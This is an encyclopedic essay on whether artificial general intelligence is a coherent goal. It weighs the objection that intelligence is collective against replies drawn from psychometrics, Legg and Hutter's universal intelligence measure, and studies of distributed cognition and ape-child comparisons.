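# Is artificial general intelligence a coherent goal? The objection that intelligence does not belong to individual minds, and the replies

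## What AGI means and what the individual-mind objection claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that can do most cognitive tasks at about human level. The word "general" distinguishes it from programs that do one thing very well, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*.

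In the 1990s, the idea of AGI was close to disreputable. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) quotes Goertzel recalling that anyone who talked of building real thinking machines was considered a nutcase. Large companies now pursue AGI openly. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a non-profit that tests AI systems, cites statements of intent from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. OpenAI's charter includes AGI in its mission statement. Musser reports that when OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, the company claimed that AGI might have arrived or be imminent.

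People use "AGI" to mean different things. Some now mean a machine far above human level, and some mean a conscious one. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) found that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values and assumptions. Much of the public argument is about how capable a machine must be to qualify, and at which tasks. Supporters of the individual-mind objection hold that AGI is a misconceived goal wherever that threshold is set. They argue that it treats general intelligence as something an isolated mind has, when human beings do not have it in isolation.

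### Definitions by process and by capability

Some people define AGI by what goes on inside the system. For example, *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) concludes that an AGI should be able to replicate human mental processes, which it then lists. Others define AGI by what a system can do, regardless of how it works. OpenAI's charter counts "highly autonomous systems" as AGI if they do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. This would include a machine that got its results in a way no human ever has.

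Even a list of mental faculties can serve as a capability definition. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide cognition into ten faculties, from perception to social cognition, but they assess only what a system can do in each, whatever the mechanism. Older definitions tend to combine requirements for mechanism and capability. Gubrud's definition requires systems that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed" (mechanism) and that people could use in nearly any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence (capability).

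The objection is much stronger against process definitions than against capability definitions. If human thinking happens partly between people, then a list of processes inside one head is incomplete, and an engineer who follows it will leave something out. A capability definition avoids this problem because it doesn't specify how the system must work.

Researchers can define AGI without saying anything about minds, but they still need a standard of comparison, and they tend to use individual people. Burnell and colleagues, for example, propose to rank each AI system against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and to report the percentage of those adults the system outperforms.

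### The argument in four steps

Critics rarely set the objection out as a formal argument. The numbering below is a reconstruction from several statements of it.

1. AGI is a single artificial system with the general intelligence that a human being has.
2. Groups, cultures and institutions produce and exercise human intelligence.
3. So an isolated mind has no such general intelligence for a machine to copy or match.
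4. So people who aim at AGI misdescribe what they are aiming at.

Premise 1 fits some accounts of AGI and not others. It fits *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AGI as "roughly as intelligent as a single human" and places it at the median of today's individuals. It also fits a November 2026 proposal from OpenAI, in which the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how smart AI may become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a score for how accurately a model predicts the next stretch of text. The company treats that score as the nearest thing it has to an IQ for models. An IQ for an AI is very nearly a pure case of the isolated-mind model, which treats intelligence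 as a quantity inside one thinker, independent of other people, tools and institutions.

But OpenAI's charter uses the plural "systems". And METR uses AGI to mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months. That definition doesn't require a single machine. So a critic who attacks premise 1 is attacking a view that only part of the field holds.

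Premise 2 has the most support but also needs the most careful wording. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) write that human intelligence is "already a collective property, not an individual one". Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. They say the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than he was. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) make a similar case for general readers in The Conversation, pointing to shared language, peer review and learning that accumulates over generations.

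Hardly anyone would deny that groups matter this much to what people can do. But premise 2 makes two different claims, that groups *produce* human intelligence and that they *exercise* it. If groups only produce it, premise 3 does not follow, because a person may well keep the abilities others gave her. If groups also exercise it, so that the thinking itself is spread across many people, premise 3 is much more plausible, but the critic then has to show that this is true of thinking in general and not just of grain accounting. The scribe could read and count, and presumably find his way around, as an individual.

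"Isolated" is also a loose term. An adult who sits an exam alone is isolated for three hours, but has spent the previous twenty years learning from other people. Nobody proposes to base the human level for AGI on people who grew up without language or teachers. A language model is not isolated in that stronger sense either, since Evans and colleagues themselves describe such models as trained on the accumulated output of human social life. If a cultural upbringing means that a person is not an isolated mind, training on that output should mean the same for a model.

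Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google and one of these critics, accepts premise 2 but stops well short of the conclusion. He co-wrote the paper that discusses the Sumerian scribe, but he also wrote an essay in 2023 with the computer scientist Peter Norvig announcing that AGI had arrived, and he told Musser in September 2026 that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He evidently thinks intelligence can be collective and AGI can still be a meaningful term, because he uses "general" to mean able to take on an open-ended range of tasks.

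### Three claims inside the objection

The objection is hard to assess partly because critics use the same sentences to make three different claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

On the causal reading, individual ability comes from society. This is an empirical claim about development and history. Researchers could test it by studying what people can do without teachers or inherited tools, and how skills build up or disappear in populations.

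On the conceptual reading, the phrase "the general intelligence of one mind" does not refer to anything. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) comes close to this view. It argues that intelligence is not a capacity that could be moved from one substrate to another, and that the idea of machines replacing it is therefore a category error. Studies of how children learn cannot settle such a claim, but a difference between individuals that remained stable when their tools and companions changed would count against it.

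On the practical reading, the objection is that a single mind is a bad goal even if someone could build it. Supporting this claim requires evidence about consequences and about what researchers would do instead.

The causal reading can be true of a person while the conceptual reading is false. Consider a surgeon. Other surgeons taught her to remove gallbladders, she uses instruments she could not make, and she depends on an anaesthetist and nurses while she works. She could not operate without all this, so the causal reading is true of her. But a hospital can put a different surgeon in the same theatre, with the same team and instruments, and see whether patients do better or worse. If the difference is reliable and persists when she moves to another hospital, then "her skill" refers to something real, and the conceptual reading is false of her.

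This proves only that the one does not follow from the other. Removing gallbladders is a narrow skill, so rejecting the conceptual reading for *general* intelligence would require finding a difference that stays with a person across many unlike tasks. Psychologists have looked for such a difference in test scores for more than a century.

Supporters of the conceptual reading tend to overlook that it also rules out saying that machines fall short of people. If a machine and a person share no scale, that claim is as mistaken as saying that the machine will overtake the person. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger call the comparison a category error, yet they also describe AI as narrow and derivative, and they dismiss talk of AI surpassing people "until" machines can take part in collective, embodied and ethical thinking. That "until" makes the question empirical again. The appeal to embodiment is a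 separate argument. It may count against intelligence in software, but it does not count against intelligence in individuals, because even a solitary animal has a body.

Supporters of the practical reading usually accept that a single system could be highly intelligent, which the conceptual reading denies. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) assume an extremely capable lone problem-solver and ask how it would behave. They worry that developers typically train systems as if the world were a fixed source of feedback. Once they release a system, other people and machines adapt to it, so the data it learned from no longer match the world it acts in. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that a superintelligence built this way is unlikely to cooperate.

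Genewein and colleagues have a partial answer. The formal measure of intelligence they use as a guide covers every task that a computer could in principle simulate, including cooperative ones, so a system that maximised it would also do well at tasks that require cooperation. They concede that in practice developers would need to go well beyond current evaluations, which mostly use static tasks.

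There is also a practical case against AGI that has little to do with the nature of minds. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the term gives a false impression of agreement, and that the promise of generality lets researchers put off deciding what a tool is for. They prefer many specific goals. Someone could accept all of this and still reject premise 2, so the paper's advice may be sound even if the individual-mind objection fails.

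### The unit of assessment

The hospital had to hold the team fixed before it could judge the surgeon's ability. Anyone who scores ability must likewise choose a *unit of assessment*, the thing whose ability is scored. It could be a person, a person using AI, an organisation, a single model, a model with its harness (the software that supplies its tools and memory and controls its steps), or a group of AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps).

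Burnell and colleagues favour scoring the whole system, including its tools, because companies often do not disclose the parts and the parts may be hard to separate. They acknowledge that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They also acknowledge that a test of memory for historical events no longer measures memory if the system can search the internet. At a minimum, they want the human participants to have the same tools.

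Genewein and colleagues compare AGI with one median person. They compare artificial superintelligence (ASI), their term for AI far above human level, with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, using only the technology and cultural artefacts available in 2010. They fix the date because education, textbooks and better technology make people more capable, so "human level" keeps moving. In the extreme case, humans could match any ASI by first building one. Genewein and colleagues therefore fully concede the causal reading, but they keep the individual as their yardstick for AGI. This seems reasonable, because once a tester has fixed the date and the equipment, what one person can do is a definite enough quantity, however much of it she owes to other people.

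Some of the dispute arises because the two sides compare AI with different things. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger compare it with eight billion people and their institutions, while a company that reports an exam result compares it with one candidate. A system could outperform nearly every individual and still be far behind science as an institution.

### Four replies

Defenders of AGI have four replies available, and these do not all attack the same step.

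One reply is that where an ability came from does not determine who has it. A surgeon who learned her skill from others still has that skill. This reply blocks the inference from premise 2 to premise 3 if groups only produce intelligence, but it is much weaker if they also exercise it.

People can also define capability without referring to a mind. An engineer can try to build a system that does most cognitive work without holding any theory of where human intelligence resides. It remains an open question whether measuring that system against humans depends on such a theory.

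Defenders can also define the system as more than a single model. If human thinkers have libraries and colleagues, an AI system can have search tools and other models, and the tester can score them all together. But the wider the boundary, the harder it is to say what has the ability, and including human helpers weakens the claim that the intelligence is *artificial*.

The last reply accepts most of the objection but argues that groups of AIs may themselves lead to AGI. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes "patchwork AGI", a general capability that appears in a network of agents none of which is general alone. In its example, agents together produce a financial report that none could produce alone. One searches for market news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis in code, and a coordinating agent assigns the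 work and writes up the result. Evans and colleagues also expect more powerful AI to come from societies of agents and people, but they offer this as a criticism of the single-mind picture. The two sides differ less about what will happen than about whether to call it AGI. Tomašev and colleagues accept that patchwork AGI may have no clear moment of arrival and that people may not recognise it at once.

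## 1904–2007: How general intelligence was defined for a single agent

Psychologists gave "general intelligence" a technical meaning about half a century before anyone tried to build it. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He attributed this to a single general factor, now known as *g*. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gave a formula for scoring the general intelligence of any agent, human or machine.

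The first premise of the individual-mind objection is that AGI is one machine with a human being's general intelligence. If researchers took that idea from the isolated-mind model, the early definitions should show the model's influence. Some of them do, though the most exact one shows little of it.

### Spearman's general factor

In Spearman's model, a person's score on a test has two parts. One is her *g* multiplied by the test's *loading*, a number for how strongly that test depends on *g*. The other part is specific to the test and includes luck on the day. With all scores on a common scale, the model is:

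score = loading × *g* + specific part

Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and an arithmetic test 0.7. A pupil whose *g* is one standard deviation above average tends to score 0.8 standard deviations above average in vocabulary and 0.7 in arithmetic. Spearman assumed that the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to one another. Only *g* can then make the two scores vary together, so the correlation between them must be 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Researchers can test the theory by subtracting the contribution of *g*, after which no correlation should remain.

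The model describes differences between people. If better schools raised every child's scores by the same amount, the averages would go up and the correlation would stay at 0.56. If every child had the same scores, there would be no *g* to estimate, however clever the children were. IQ is relative in a similar way. William Stern's original quotient divided a child's mental age by her real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Testers today set the average at 100.

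So *g* does not explain where ability comes from. Someone who thinks people get their abilities from teachers, language and inherited tools can accept every correlation Spearman found. Some psychologists allowed for such influences in their theories. Raymond Cattell, for example, distinguished fluid intelligence, a flexible and supposedly innate ability to handle new problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person picks up over time.

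### Is there anything behind the correlations?

Spearman's original theory failed when it was tested. The statistician Cosma Shalizi recounts in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that larger and more varied sets of scores contained correlations that *g* could not explain. Psychologists responded by adding factors, or by arranging the factors in a hierarchy with *g* at the top.

Shalizi accepts these models as summaries of data but denies that they reveal a cause. They rely on factor analysis, which finds weighted sums of the scores that capture as much as possible of how the scores vary together. If all the tests correlate positively, then as a matter of algebra there must be a leading factor on which every test has a positive loading. Shalizi gets a similar result from a table of car models. His leading factor rises with price, engine size, weight and horsepower and falls with fuel economy,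 so it is essentially a measure of the car's size. This factor is a useful description of the cars, but it doesn't explain how any of them works.

Shalizi's best example is a model that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson devised in the 1910s. He programmed a version with 2,766 independent abilities and gave 1,000 imaginary people random amounts of each. He then made up eleven tests, each of which used a random selection from a shared pool of 500 abilities, plus some abilities of its own. A person's score on a test was the sum of their amounts of the abilities it used, plus a little noise.

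These imaginary people have no general intelligence by design. Yet when Shalizi ran a standard factor analysis on their scores, a single factor described 48% of the variance, and the data passed a standard check for whether one factor was enough. Over 1,000 repetitions, that share averaged 29%. He says about a third is typical for real intelligence tests.

The tests correlate because the abilities they use overlap. One test used 478 of the 500 shared abilities and another used 462, so they must have at least 440 in common. Including the abilities specific to each test, they used 506 and 612, which implies a correlation of about 0.79. Shalizi's software gave these two tests loadings of 0.955 and 0.829, whose product is also about 0.79. Spearman's multiplication rule therefore works here even though no *g* produced the correlations.

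Shalizi argues that the heritability of *g*, which its defenders sometimes point out, does not support their case, because a sum of heritable things is heritable whether or not the sum means anything. Height and the level of certain fats in the blood are both heritable, so a score that added them together would be heritable too.

The blogger Dalliard replied in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* that Shalizi's case rests on three errors and omits the best evidence for *g*. Legg and Hutter summarise the mainstream case as being that well-run intelligence tests all measure roughly the same thing, and that people's results are stable over time and predict academic performance. Shalizi grants much of this, accepting that almost any set of mental tests will correlate positively and that IQ may predict grades or salaries to some extent. He also concedes that Thomson's model is too tidy, since real test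 scores usually fail the one-factor check that the model's simulated scores passed.

Stability and prediction show that the scores are useful, but both would also appear if, as in Thomson's model, each person had a large set of abilities that she kept from one test to the next. So they don't show whether the scores have one cause or many. Shalizi, who doesn't claim to have disproved *g*, argues that more correlations won't settle the question and that psychologists would need other kinds of data or new experiments.

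Shalizi gives good reasons to doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, but his criticism does not support the objection that intelligence does not belong to individual minds, because all 2,766 abilities in his simulation belong to individuals.

People usually take intelligence tests alone and with the same materials, so we can't tell from their scores whether their ranking would stay the same if they had different colleagues or tools. The scores do predict school performance, which is some evidence that it would, because pupils have teachers and classmates. Moving a surgeon to a new hospital and checking her results would be a much more direct test. The method isn't specific to individuals, since researchers have also applied it to groups, where they call the result the c factor.

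The correlations behind *g* hold among people, but they need not hold among machines. A person who can complete number sequences can usually do other things too, but a programmer can write software that completes number sequences and does nothing else. Legg and Hutter raise this objection to a proposal to call an agent intelligent if it excels at every validated test of human intelligence. They point out that a bundle of special-purpose programs might get a respectable IQ and be next to useless outside the tests.

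### Turing's respondent and the first uses of "AGI"

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested a way to test for intelligence without defining it. A judge exchanges typed messages with a respondent that may be a person or a computer. Turing proposed that people should accept a computer as intelligent if judges can't reliably tell it from a person.

This test fits the first premise better than *g* does, because the judge compares the machine with one human being. A machine can fail by knowing more than one person would. Legg and Hutter report that a human contestant once failed such a test, and that a judge explained that no human being would have "that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". A system with the combined knowledge of a whole university would have to hide most of it to pass.

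But the judge sees only text and cannot tell how many minds produced it, so the respondent could be a committee. The philosopher Ned Block imagined that it could be an enormous table of ready-made answers, which would pass the test without any real intelligence. Someone drawn to the individual-mind objection might add that the intelligence in such a table belongs to the people who wrote the answers. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. Legg and Hutter respond to Searle by assessing the room as a whole. If the man and his rules together can do everything that someone who understood Chinese could do, they see no practical difference. They have therefore already chosen a unit to assess, and it has several parts.

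Gubrud's 1997 definition of "artificial general intelligence" is ambiguous about whether intelligence belongs to an individual. It refers to the brain, which belongs to one person, but also to industrial and military operations, which usually take many people. When Legg and Goertzel took up the term in the 2000s, they were mainly interested in breadth. Goertzel defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", which doesn't mention a mind or a human being. Legg and Hutter illustrate the contrast between broad and narrow ability with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers modified it.

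### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter began by surveying psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. They quoted ten and remarked that all of them, like practically every proposed definition, treat intelligence as "a property of an individual who is interacting with an external environment". Critics could cite this as a very clear statement of the isolated-mind model. Legg and Hutter extracted their own definition from these, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They replaced "individual" with "agent", a term they defined very loosely when they put the definition into mathematics.

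The mathematics starts with an agent and an environment that exchange signals. The agent sends actions, and the environment sends back observations and a *reward*, a number for how well the agent is doing. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If the guess is right, the agent keeps the coins. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time, while none and two are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

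Legg and Hutter define an agent's success in one environment as the total reward it can expect to collect there. They consider only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1, so that no single environment can outweigh the rest. They include all such environments that a computer program could in principle simulate, and there are infinitely many of these.

They could not count all of these equally, so they gave more weight to simpler ones. They measure the complexity of an environment by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, which is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a very short program can print it, whereas a long random string has a high one. Each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a K of 1 gets a weight of 0.5, one with a K of 2 gets 0.25, and so on. The agent's score is the sum of its expected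 rewards, each multiplied by the weight of the environment:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, E is the set of all the environments, V is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight both to keep the sum finite and to reward agents that favour simple explanations. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10, although a polynomial also fits all four numbers and gives 58 as the next one. They prefer 10 because they sensibly assume that the simplest explanation is the most likely. Simple does not mean easy, though, since an extremely complex environment could still give the full reward whatever the agent did.

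Deep Blue would do very badly on this measure, because chess is only one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue would get little reward in the others. A crude program that kept a table of which actions had led to reward would score higher. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier, gets the highest possible score. It weighs every computable explanation of what it has seen and picks the action with the best expected result, which no real computer could do.

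Legg and Hutter don't know where a human would fall on this scale. They suggest that people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses. The measure therefore includes no human level, which counts against the first premise of the objection, at least as a description of this definition.

### Two agents and a team

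To see how the formula applies to groups, suppose there are only three environments, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Agent A is excellent in the simplest one and poor in the others. Agent B is fairly good in all three. A team of both always sends the member who does better in the environment at hand.

| | Weight | Agent A | Agent B | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
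| Environment 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Environment 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.675 |

A's score is 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025, or 0.525. B's is 0.6 × 0.875, which is also 0.525. The specialist and the all-rounder count as equally intelligent because the formula keeps only the total. The team scores 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.075, or 0.675, more than either member.

This generously assumes that the team always chooses the right member and uses no resources in choosing. Someone has to recognise the environment and know who is good at what. If the team chose by tossing a coin, it would average 0.525 and gain nothing from having two members. If it chose wrongly every time, it would score only 0.375. Choosing can also take time or money. If this reduced the team's reward by more than about 0.17 in each environment, the team would do worse than either member alone.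 Part of the team's intelligence is therefore its ability to choose, and a group that chooses badly can be less intelligent than its members.

The team in this example does only what at least one member could do alone. A and B don't divide the work within a task or teach each other anything. The example shows only that the formula can score a group, and that a group's score can differ from the average of its members' scores.

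### Where the agent ends

The mathematics does not distinguish the team from A or B. Legg and Hutter define an agent as a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far. They say it could be an algorithm, or even "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard", and they place no limits on its internal workings. A company that receives letters and sends out replies would qualify. AIXI has the highest score of any agent, and a team counts as an agent, so no team could score higher.

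The formula does require a boundary between agent and environment. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), a review, classes it among definitions of intelligence as a relationship between the two, which can't exist until someone has decided which is which. Discussing a psychologist's definition of intelligence as the abilities a person needs to get on in a particular culture, Legg and Hutter comment that culture is naturally part of the agent's environment. They also like the idea of *dynamic* tests, in which the examiner sets problems, gives feedback and watches how fast the candidate learns, and they propose to automate the examiner. This makes the examiner, who is also the teacher, part of the environment too.

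This choice is legitimate, but it isn't the only one. Suppose A can telephone B for advice. If A alone is the agent, B is a useful part of A's surroundings, like a library, but if A and B together are the agent, the phone calls are part of how it thinks. The two people give the same answers either way, but the score belongs to a different agent. Someone who believes that intelligence is collective can count the group as the agent and use the formula unchanged. Legg and Hutter take the agent as given, whereas *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) treats the definition itself as problematic and focuses on individuation, the process by which intelligent agents become distinct.

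Drawing the boundary around software causes a further difficulty. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, points out that software does nothing until hardware runs it, and that it succeeds or fails only in an environment, which includes the people who judge the results. Changing the hardware or the judges can change the outcome even if the software stays the same. He concludes that claims about success based on software alone are pointless. He calls making such claims *computational dualism*, after Descartes' separation of mind and body, and prefers to describe software, body and environment together. This is close to the individual-mind objection, but Bennett objects to separating the supposed mind from its machine and surroundings, and he includes other people only as part of those surroundings.

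He also repeats a technical criticism of the measure. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or strictly on the *reference machine* that runs the programs. Bennett says that the right choice of machine can make any software agent score as optimal. If a different language made the third environment in the toy case the simplest and the first the most complex, the weights would be 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. B would still score 0.525, but A would drop to about 0.26, so the tie was partly a product of the language. The team would still be ahead, at about 0.56, because a team that always chooses correctly and without overhead can't do worse than its members under any weights.

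Legg and Hutter's measure is less absolute than it looks, because rankings can change with the reference machine. They admit this and say that nobody has found an elegant solution, but they expect the effect to be small for highly capable agents as long as the machine is simple.

It isn't a practical test either, because no program can calculate K in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) states that the original is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter suggested testing an agent on a large random sample of environments and replacing K with a quantity that is computable because it also counts how long a program takes to run. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the measure still works when restricted to a smaller set of environments. But the tester then has to choose the set, and much of the generality that made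 the formula attractive depends on that choice.

Legg and Hutter have also considered groups of agents. With Genewein and other colleagues, they wrote a 2026 report that lists large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence.

### Halpin's genealogy

Halpin (2025), in *Artificial intelligence versus collective intelligence*, tells a different history, in which AI assumed an isolated mind from the start. He argues that AI presupposes the autonomous individual of John Locke's and Immanuel Kant's liberal philosophy, and that AI researchers set out to automate that individual's intelligence. His main evidence is Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, economist and political scientist who, Halpin says, explicitly connected his AI research to a wider programme for perfecting capitalism. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus powerfully attacked this early AI, but Halpin thinks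 that later work on neural networks still put intelligence in the individual.

He considers this a poor description of large language models, which he regards as statistical models of the human language on the Web. He recommends collective intelligence instead, in which computers connect human and machine thinking. He credits the idea to J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart, two pioneers of networked computing.

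Halpin has a point about the sources, since the ten definitions that Legg and Hutter started from do treat intelligence as belonging to an individual, and their formula still describes a single agent facing an outside world. But their agent departs from Kant's idea of an autonomous being, which gives itself its own law. Legg and Hutter's agent gets its goal from the environment as rewards, which they say is exactly how people train animals. It also doesn't have to be a person, be conscious, or be a single thing internally.

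Simon's early work on organisations, which preceded his work on AI, also fits poorly with a definition of intelligence for a single agent. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) he argued that individuals know too little, and can work out too little, to be fully rational on their own, which makes them nearly the opposite of self-sufficient reasoners. Organisations help, he argued, by dividing up decisions and supplying people with information and aims. His idea of *bounded rationality* is still used to study institutions. *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson, 2024) applies it to AI's place in the economy.

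Halpin could answer that Simon still began with the individual and brought in the organisation to make up for the individual's limits, and that the programs Simon helped to write imitated one person solving a problem. That seems fair about the programs. But it doesn't show that everyone who has aimed at AGI since then has inherited the assumption, and Simon's beliefs have no bearing on whether a formula can be used to score a company.

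Halpin's political claim, that the goal of AI is to manage people and preserve existing power relations, needs separate support. If the companies that build AI do have this goal, they could presumably pursue it with a network of thousands of agents as well as with a single model.

People who want to describe AI in collective terms have also used Simon's work. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* borrows his phrase "artificial systems of human society" and groups large models with markets and state bureaucracies, because all three process information in ways that let many people coordinate.

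## 1978–2021: Evidence that human intelligence depends on groups

Premise 2 of the individual-mind objection is that groups, cultures and institutions both produce and exercise human intelligence. Researchers have compared children with apes, and large groups of learners with small ones, to find out where abilities come from. Others have given teams something like an IQ test to find out whether a group can have a general ability. Most of these experiments date from after 2000, but psychologists and philosophers had argued well before then that much of a person's thinking happens outside the head.

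### Thinking outside the head

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky died in 1934, and many English-speaking readers first met his ideas in *Mind in Society* (1978), an edited selection of his work. He argued that children first do things with other people and only later do them alone. For example, a baby reaches for a toy that is too far away, and her mother fetches it. After a while the baby's failed grasp becomes a way of pointing.

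Vygotsky also thought that testers miss something when they test children alone. He described two ten-year-olds who both perform like typical eight-year-olds, so that Stern's quotient would give each an IQ of 80. With an adult's help, one can solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds and the other only those meant for nine-year-olds. He called the gap between what a child can do alone and with help the *zone of proximal development*. The example is a good reason not to rely on solitary tests, but it is weak evidence against individual ability, since the two children get the same help and still differ.

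*Cognition in the Wild* (1995), by the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, examines how adults work together to navigate a US Navy ship. Near land, sailors on each side of the ship sighted landmarks and telephoned the bearings to a colleague, who wrote them down. Another sailor drew each bearing as a line on the chart, and the lines crossed at the ship's position. On one trip into harbour the gyrocompass failed, so the crew had to correct every bearing by arithmetic. After some confusion, they settled into a division of labour that nobody had planned.

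Hutchins offers much better evidence than Vygotsky that groups *exercise* intelligence, because several people shared the calculation of a ship's position. But in open water a single sailor on watch calculated it alone. The navy used a team near land because the ship needed a new position every few minutes, and one person could not work that fast.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that even objects can be part of a mind. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas another person, Inga, remembers it. They say that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was at that address before he looked, because he always carries the notebook and trusts it.

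Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, also philosophers, replied that being coupled to a mind is not the same as being part of it. For example, a singer in a cathedral adjusts to the echo, but the cathedral walls are not singing. Adams and Aizawa accept that Otto depends on his notebook, but they doubt there is a reason to count the notebook as thinking, because marks on paper mean something only when people give them a meaning.

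Neither position gives premise 2 much support, since Otto with his notebook is still one thinker. If Clark and Chalmers are right, testers have drawn the boundary of the individual too narrowly. Clark and Chalmers do suggest, briefly, that one person's mind might extend into another's.

### Children and apes

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested two competing explanations for why people are cleverer than other apes. If people have more general intelligence, a young child should beat a chimpanzee at every kind of task by a similar margin. If the difference is mainly that people learn so well from one another, a child who hasn't yet learned much should be ahead only in social tasks.

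They gave the same sixteen tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged about two and a half. Each took the tests individually, over three to five hours in total. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two quantities was larger. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution. The table gives the proportion of correct responses overall and for some of the tasks.

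| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Telling useful tools from useless ones | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to get a reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks partly because of the study's design. According to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees. Five-year-olds would presumably have outscored the chimpanzees. The social scores are more informative, because the children's were twice as high as the chimpanzees', and a general advantage in memory or learning speed should have raised the physical scores too.

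Some of the results do not fit the averages. The children did better than both ape species on three of the four tasks about causes, and all three required a judgement before acting. Herrmann and colleagues therefore concede that humans may be specialised for understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

The primatologist Frans de Waal and several colleagues argued in a 2008 letter to *Science* that the comparison was unfair, because human experimenters tested both groups, which meant that only the children were dealing with their own species. The children also had a parent in the room. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, reporting that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no significant difference when apes dealt with other apes instead of people. They also found that the children were shyer than the apes in a separate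 temperament test, and that shyness was unrelated to social scores. These findings make it less likely that nervous apes explain a gap as large as 86% to 10%, although they don't account for every advantage of being tested by one's own species.

"General intelligence" has an unusual meaning in this study. Herrmann and colleagues asked why species differ, and their result is compatible with any amount of *g*, because *g* describes differences between people. The skill they did find also belongs to individuals. A two-year-old who learns quickly from a demonstration has that ability herself, though she needs a demonstrator to use it.

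The paper claims that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills. Of the paper's claims, this one would support premise 2 most if true. Nobody could ethically test it by experiment, so researchers have instead studied what happens to adults who lose access to a culture, and to skills when few people are left to practise them.

### The ratchet

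Michael Tomasello, one of the researchers who tested the apes, compares human culture to a ratchet, which turns forwards and doesn't slip back. Someone improves a tool, other people copy the improvement, and the next generation starts from there. Over many generations, this produces *cumulative culture*, knowledge and skills that no one person could have invented in a lifetime. Chimpanzees also learn some habits from one another, but they show little sign of building on them.

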